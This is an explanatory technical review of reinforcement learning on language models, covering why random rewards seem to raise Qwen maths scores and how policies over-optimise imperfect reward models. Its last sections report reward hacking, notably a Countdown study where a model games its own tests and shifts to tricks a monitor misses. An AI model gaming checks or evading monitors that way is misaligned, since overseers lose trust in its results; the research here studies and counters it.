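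Most other models did not respond this way. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only when trained with correct rewards, and their scores stayed roughly level with format, incorrect-label and random rewards. Llama models often stayed flat or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from every reward except the random one, so the coin-toss result applies mainly to Qwen's mathematics models.

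### Why the updates should cancel

GRPO penalises correct answers that go unrewarded, so random rewards give correct answers no overall advantage, even when most of the rewarded answers are correct. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct. A fair coin rewards about six correct answers and two wrong ones, and leaves the same mix unrewarded. GRPO subtracts the group average, which raises the probability of the eight rewarded answers and lowers that of the other eight, so the effects on the correct answers cancel out.

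Random advantages cancel for the same reason as independent zero-mean errors, so the average update over many possible runs is zero. In a single run they don't cancel exactly, so the policy drifts and may end up better or worse by luck. A gain that recurs across runs needs another explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards using different algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward between pairs of answers. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one random seed and fell under another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not.

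### The clipping argument

Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, the rule that ignores some updates once a probability has moved too far. In their setup the policy writes 1,024 answers and then makes eight updates, with 128 answers in each. At the first update no probability has moved yet, so clipping does nothing. After that, with a 20% limit, the effect of a random advantage depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

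- Between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both count, and they cancel on average.
- Above 1.2, only negative advantages still count, so the average push is downward.
- Below 0.8, only positive advantages still count, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore pulls tokens back towards their earlier probabilities. But because no probability can exceed 1, this pull works differently for common tokens.

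| Probability when sampled | Downward push starts above | Upward push starts below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 (impossible) | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

No token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can get the downward push, so the token at 0.85 never does. The token at 0.02 gets it after its probability rises by 0.004. Over many rounds, this difference should make common tokens more common and reinforce the policy's most frequent behaviour.

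This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The common token is pushed upward only after its probability falls from 0.85 to below 0.68 within a few small updates, which probably doesn't happen often.

In the experiments, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. The team removed clipping in three ways, and none gave a reliable gain. But two of the three allowed only one update per batch, so those runs had an eighth as many updates. The third deleted clipping from the loss, and some seeds reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, while the revised abstract of February 2026 uses clipping bias to explain the result.

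### The habit that training strengthened

Clipping affects every model, so it can't explain by itself why Qwen's mathematics models gained and others didn't. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which a model writes a program and predicts its output without running it. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short Python program, predicts that it would print 10.816653826391969, and concludes that the answer is 3√13.

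Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained code. With random rewards, the share rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. If these two rates had stayed fixed, the increase in code use alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the gain.

The team also induced the behaviour directly, by starting each answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points but cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of the rest, so reinforcing that behaviour would not help.

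Code, however, accounts for only part of the gains. When only answers without Python could earn rewards, the format reward stopped working, but the incorrect-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept the clipping argument but think clipping brings out memorised answers. MATH-500 was public long before Qwen2.5's release, so its questions and solutions may have been in the model's training data.

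Researchers tested whether models had already seen benchmark questions by showing them only the first 60% of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

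It doesn't follow that random rewards worked by retrieving those memories, so the team built a clean test, RandomCalculation. A program generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers are often long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close:

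reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

With a reward computed from the model's answer and the true one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

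Random rewards clearly don't help Qwen on every task. But besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 by testing long chains of exact arithmetic, where a habit that helps with competition problems may not help. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the questions with a different story, so it may have memorised how to handle certain questions rather than their answers.

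Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the network. As Qwen trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose. The team then traced the effect in Qwen to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons raised or lowered performance on the contaminated questions.

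But the study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. It also found a slight gain on LiveMathBench, where memory can't help. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the study suggests that it had learned to lay out its solutions better.

### A starting score that was too low

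Better layout could also account for much of the gain on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained base models score much worse when the question is wrapped in the official chat template, the standard text and markers that set off a user's message. Without the template, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as high as it did after training on random rewards. Training may have mostly taught it to handle the template.

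Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar complaint about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of these papers reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model. But this comparison mixes evaluation setups, and a more favourable setup might raise the trained models' scores too.

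A result from Shao and colleagues' own team avoids that problem. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, without any training, a prompt irrelevant to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

### Entropy and the strength of the policy

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as the main reason random rewards appear to work. They repeated the experiment with Shao and colleagues' training settings but different software and a different prompt. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved and runs with it sometimes declined, roughly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues had seen.

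They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and conclude that clipping provides no useful signal. The ratio alone doesn't show this, because the ordinary part averages to zero, while the corrections could add up over many updates. Suppose each update combines a constant push of size 1 with a random step of size 17. After N updates the pushes add up to N and the random steps typically to 17√N, so the two are equal after 289 updates, and the disputed runs lasted at least 300. The clipping corrections could therefore matter despite their size if they all pointed the same way. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping argument.

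Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible answers. During training on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping but could rise without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so it can improve without a fall in entropy. Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a policy can become more certain of wrong answers. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

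Their own explanation is that strong policies benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Take a group of G answers, of which c are correct. The damage is the total advantage that the correct answers would get from correct rewards, minus what they get from random ones (before division by the standard deviation):

average damage = c(G − c) / G, with variance c(G − c) / 4G

With 8 correct answers out of 16, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66. This fits the team's observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training when it is already high.

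It doesn't explain why accuracy should rise, though. Correct rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage of exactly 4 in the first case and 1.75 in the second, so the average damage always equals that total advantage. The formula is also symmetrical, so the average damage is the same for a weak policy with 2 correct answers out of 16 as for a strong one with 14.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, then collapsed around step 150. With clipping, its gains were comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, weaker but possibly just as contaminated, made no similar gain. So the effect isn't limited to Qwen, and contamination doesn't guarantee it. But Chen and colleagues report contamination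 on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and its teacher, so the Llama result doesn't clearly show that random rewards can produce gains without contamination.

The three accounts disagree on these points:

| | Shao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does clipping drive the gain? | Yes, at least in part | Yes | No |
| What does training bring out? | Useful habits such as code reasoning | Memorised answers | What a strong policy already does well |
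| What happens without clipping? | No reliable gain, though some seeds improve | Not tested | Accuracy often improves |
| Do gains require contamination? | Not claimed | Yes, for reliable gains | No |

### Gains on new problems

The best evidence that contamination isn't required came in autumn 2026. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. Shao and colleagues had seen no benefit on this model family.

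At the end of general pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. After a little more training on more selective data, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, with four of eight runs reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

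Part of such an average gain might come from arithmetic, because a policy at 13.5% accuracy has much more room to rise than to fall. If random updates are equally likely to multiply or divide its odds of success by e² (about 7.4), its accuracy ends up at either 54% or 2%. The average is 28%, about double the starting accuracy, even though the updates favour neither direction.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation. They trained the 2.5% and 13.5% versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since both versions learned from the same wrongly rewarded answers, the number of such answers can't account for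 the difference between them.

In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and give the answer on a final line, one of the 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% for a later version of the model. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Training seems to have strengthened the model's existing way of answering, and Mao and colleagues accept that this could be as superficial as a more reliable style of writing out solutions.

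The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. No single account fits all the results. The most plausible reading is that random updates sometimes push a policy towards a way of answering it had already learned, perhaps with help from clipping. If so, the gain is largest where the starting prompt brought out that ability poorly, and memorised questions can add to the gain on MATH-500.

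### Random reward as a control

A new reward signal can therefore raise a score without telling the policy anything useful. *Spurious Rewards* recommends including runs with meaningless rewards as a control, much as a drug trial includes a placebo. Comparing with the random-reward run changes how the results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B look:

| Reward | Gain over the starting model | Gain over random rewards |
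|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 5.7 |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| Format | 13.8 | −7.6 |

A paper that reported only the first column could present the format reward as a success, although it did worse than random rewards. The 2.7 points for incorrect labels are weak evidence, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 questions. The second column doesn't exactly measure what each reward taught the model, because two rewards can produce similar gains in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, the share of answers containing code rose, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

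Some methods pass this test easily, as BLEU did on Qwen2.5-7B in Chang and colleagues' experiments. The control can also be useful for methods that don't change the model's weights. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts messages about reward into the prompt and lets the model try again. On Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better with its own rewards than with meaningless ones, but the model also did better with meaningless rewards than it did without the method, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra attempts.

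This control is still needed when clipping is switched off. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a reward based on format and length still produced gains without clipping. That result rules out clipping as the only cause of the gains, but a poorly measured starting score or random drift could still explain them.

For a fair comparison, the random-reward run should use the same prompt, learning rate and number of updates as the run it is compared with. It should also reward about the same share of answers, because that share affects how fast the policy changes. The comparison must also include several seeds. In Mao and colleagues' most successful case, half the runs improved sharply and half did not, so even the average of eight runs has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Reporting only the seed with the best test score would reintroduce information about the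 correct answers, because the test score depends on them.

Testing on one model family isn't enough either. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often didn't improve other models.

Whether random rewards appear to work depends as much on the test questions as on the model. On MATH-500, random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct ones. The AIME 2025 questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. On that test, majority-vote, format, incorrect-label and random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

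## Systematic errors and over-optimisation

Learned reward models and most automatic checks measure quality better than a coin toss but worse than a perfect reward would. When a policy optimises such a partly correct reward, the outcome depends less on the size of the reward's errors than on whether the policy can produce more outputs that cause them.

### Selecting with an imperfect score

Suppose that, over a policy's answers to a prompt, the true reward and the reward model's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in true reward also have correlation ρ. A standard result for normal distributions gives the chance that the two differences have the same sign:

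pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model reached 62% accuracy on summaries from their feedback-trained policy, which implies a correlation of about 0.37.

In best-of-16, the highest of 16 normally distributed scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. An answer with score s has an expected true reward of ρs, so with ρ = 0.37 the expected true gain is 0.37 × 1.77, or 0.65. The gain in the reward model's score is nearly three times as large. The difference is due to regression to the mean, because the top-scoring answer is usually better than average but its score also usually includes an error in its favour.

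| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | True gain, best-of-16 | True gain, best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 62% | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 2.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.24 |

Under these assumptions a weak reward model disappoints but does no harm. Even 55% accuracy gives a gain, and drawing more samples always helps.

The formula uses accuracy about the true reward, which accuracy against human labels understates. If each labeler also perceives quality with an independent normal error, then two people who agree on 65% of pairs (roughly the researchers' rate on such summaries) each have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth. The reward model's correlation with the truth is then 0.37 / 0.67, or 0.55, and best-of-16 gains almost one standard deviation.

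Policy training behaves in the same way. If training fully solves the objective with a KL penalty, the gains are:

gain in score = √(2 × KL), gain in true reward = ρ × √(2 × KL)

Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for a score that equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise. Any gain in the score then splits between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances, so the true reward must rise whenever the score does. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so noise of this kind can't fully explain the drop.

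### How improvement turns into decline

The normal model assumes that the relationship between score and quality stays the same however far the policy moves. This assumption fails when errors are tied to a feature the policy can learn to produce. Length is a simple, familiar example.

Let ℓ be an answer's length, in standard deviations above the starting policy's average, and let its true reward be ℓ − ℓ²/8. Longer answers are better up to ℓ = 4 and worse after that. The preference data contain almost no answers that long, so the reward model learns that longer is better and gives each answer a score of ℓ. On pairs from the starting policy, it makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred million. Training then makes the answers longer:

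| Average length | KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain in true reward | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 | almost 0% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls from 100% to almost zero because the policy's answers change. The error has the same sign for every very long answer, so extra samples don't cancel it as they would zero-mean noise.

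Real reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar outputs, though less sharply. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared each response that a policy wrote during training with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the reward model's training data gave no reason to expect at that point. The reward model agreed with the simulated ground truth on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. By the formula above, this corresponds to a fall in correlation from about 0.73 to 0.25. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so errors on them can matter in a long training run even if, as Shang and colleagues found, they are harmless in a short one.

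The usual measure of the damage such errors do is regret, the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the trained one. If the average error on the data is ε and every possible output makes up at least a share c of the data, then a policy that maximises the score has a regret of at most ε/c. With an average error of 0.001 and a share of 1%, the limit is 0.1. But a paragraph of text has far more possible versions than any dataset can cover, so c is practically zero and the limit is too large to be useful. The main result of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) is that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

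### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves, can fail completely to limit the damage from reward errors if those errors are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

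The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time but occasionally writes something with a huge error. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the starting policy, and the new policy raises that probability to 10/t. Since each of these outputs has an error above t, together they add at least 10 to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, and what it would require if the errors were normally distributed.

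| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it in the new policy | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 500,000 |

With heavy tails, the policy can get the same extra score with a penalty that shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 99.99% of its outputs are no better than before training. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because any weight multiplied by a number near zero is still near zero.

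The theorem applies only when the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed. It shows only that such policies exist and score well. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely drive both the score and the KL divergence up without limit, in which case the true reward might still improve. Capping the reward prevents this failure, so a check that returns only 0 or 1 can't cause it.

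They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward to any level. Independence is essential. In the length example, the errors are light-tailed but depend on the same feature as the true reward, and quality still declines.

Experiments on two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, tested which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain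 only about 0.02 in average score.

Heavy tails probably don't explain why ordinary reward models fail, although two small models from several years ago are weak evidence. The team also accepts that real errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case the encouraging theorem doesn't apply either.

### The curves of 2020 and 2022

The first measurements of over-optimisation in language models used human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty from one policy to the next. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences, as in the lower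 rows of the length table.

Two years later, Gao and colleagues traced the whole curve with their simulated ground truth. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in ground-truth reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The length example follows the first formula exactly, with α = 1.41 and β = 0.25. In general, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

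The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because it implies infinitely fast improvement at the start, which must be wrong.

Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly postponed the decline. For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 1/3, the gain peaks at 2.5, at a KL divergence of 55. Reducing β to 1/4 raises the peak to 5.0 and moves it to a KL divergence of 403.

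More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the ground-truth reward, whereas using four times as much data improved it substantially. The team found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

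Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between score and ground truth.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. They did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could.

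### Tests with newer models

The 2022 study found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. No method can then gain more than:

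σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

The KL term gives square-root growth, but the data term limits it, because a policy can't select for quality differences that the comparisons don't reveal. Past that limit, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The useful KL divergence grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 nats.

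To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true gain for each amount of data. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, these are the shares of variation that different formulas explained:

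| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The first two formulas are indistinguishable for that model, but the results for the larger reward models with error-free labels favoured the first. Either way, returns to data diminish sharply. √(log M) grows by only 40% from the smallest dataset (600 comparisons) to the largest (300,000). The pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser, when the team drew labels at random according to the gap in reward, which changed a third of them.

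Each prompt in the experiment supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates ideal training with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy, so their results are weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs, where decline is most likely.

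For model judges and reasoning models, the evidence comes from individual training runs rather than fitted curves. In the Python experiment of Plesner and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter judge's scores kept rising while real performance fell, the same pattern as in 2020. Most rewards for reasoning models check only the final answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can then exploit accidental patterns in the training problems while its written reasoning still looks plausible. Exploiting a reward in ways its designers didn't intend is called reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have themselves reported reward hacking in recent frontier models, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated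 as models have improved.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the point where quality peaks, and the timing doesn't have to be exact. In the length example, the best stopping point is a KL divergence of 8. Stopping at 4 keeps 91% of the possible gain and stopping at 16 keeps 83%, but stopping at 32 keeps none of it. The peak is hard to locate because the reward model's score rises throughout training, so a developer needs another measure of quality, such as human comparisons of saved versions of the policy.

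A KL penalty has much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the ground-truth reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle sooner but didn't improve its quality at a given distance, and the reward model overrated it by more at that distance than without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The weight is also hard to choose in advance. In the length example, a weight of 0.25 leads exactly to the peak, but 0.125 loses the entire gain.

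Staying close to the starting policy can also slow learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the starting policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Policy gradient first makes that response exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. Penalising distance from the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the collapse. Repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference policy to the latest policy does prevent it, but the analysis assumes a correct reward. With a flawed reward, each reset would also loosen the constraint that keeps the policy near the reward model's training data.

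Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering policy updates towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, instead of penalising distance from the reference policy. This targets the problem more directly, because moving away from the reference policy is harmful only where the reward model is wrong.

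### Several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging works well if their errors are independent. If five reward models with independent errors each have a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, their average has a correlation of 0.66, and the best-of-16 gain rises from 0.65 to 1.17 standard deviations. If the errors of any two models instead have a correlation of 0.8, the gain rises only to 0.70.

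Reward models trained on the same data with the same architecture are probably closer to the second case. Dai and colleagues describe more cautious ways to combine them, such as using the lowest score or lowering the reward when the models disagree. These methods help when disagreement signals an error. But if all five reward models have learned that longer is better, they will all score an overlong answer too highly, and the policy can still exploit the shared error. Dai and colleagues conclude from earlier work that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

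### Fresh preference data

Collecting new comparisons during training deals with shared errors more directly. In the length example, labels collected once the average length had reached 4 would favour the shorter answer half the time, and a reward model trained on them would stop rewarding extra length.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer divides training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and trains a new reward model before each one. Adding up the rounds gives:

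R(d) = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain from k rounds is βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 1/3, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 2.5 to 5.9. The team didn't test this estimate, and it is probably too optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The formula must also fail when k is very large, since it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Fresh data doesn't reduce the part of the error that α captures, which is regression to the mean.

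More data of the same kind helps much less. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 70% to 71.1% would add only 0.05 standard deviations to the best-of-16 gain. Fresh labels therefore help mainly because they cover the outputs the policy now produces, and their number matters less.

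### Keeping to familiar outputs

If new labels are too expensive, the developer can discourage the policy from producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict the next token in its preference data as well as the score. During policy training, any token to which the reward model assigns too low a probability gets the lowest possible value, while other tokens keep their normal value. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting policy, including moves towards outputs that the preference data covers well.

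The team proves that this method steadily improves the policy until it is the best policy that uses only familiar tokens. In their experiments, it prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives. But the proof concerns the reward model's score, and the reward model still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs with familiar responses. Familiar tokens can also form an unfamiliar answer, such as one that repeats a normal sentence twenty times. The restriction also rules out good answers that the preference data doesn't include.

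### Imperfect detectors

Developers can also try to catch reward hacking as it happens. A monitor, such as a simple rule or another language model, flags suspicious outputs, and the developer lowers their reward. The monitor is then part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit the monitor's blind spots. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may miss hacks that appear later.

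In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model had to return a solution and a test for it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first trick and no cases of the other two.

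A penalty for flagged outputs eliminated the first trick, but the policy then removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of its outputs, and the monitor did not detect this cheating. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The team's alternative, called GRAFT, keeps the reward unchanged and adds two small sets of weights to the model. Outputs that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, and flagged outputs update only one, which the developer deletes after training. Before the deletion, the policy used the first trick in up to 38% of outputs. Afterwards, it hardly ever cheated in any way. On a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, the share of problems it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team deleted the same weights but let every output update both sets, the policy still cheated about 22% of the time, so separating the updates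 was essential.

It is less clear why the undetected tricks also disappeared. The team suggests that a model already earning full reward through the first trick gains little by discovering others, and in Countdown the others never spread. This explanation can't account for some smaller experiments, in which the model kept using undetected tricks during training but deleting the weights still removed most of those tricks.

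One of those experiments used simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and added 0.1 to the reward for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the policy learned to use "indeed" every time. Across six such tasks, GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method tested, though it often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did.

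The team also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recorded coding sessions instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT-trained model never did, while a model trained on data with all the cheating removed cheated on roughly 30%. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the team trained only one model per method, so the results don't show a clear advantage for GRAFT in normal use.

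The team deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so these experiments don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were also fixed rules with simple blind spots, and language models acting as monitors may behave differently. GRAFT can also fail. If what the deleted weights learn from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones, the undetected hacks survive. If the policy starts cheating on every attempt during training, it produces no honest solutions for the remaining weights to learn from.
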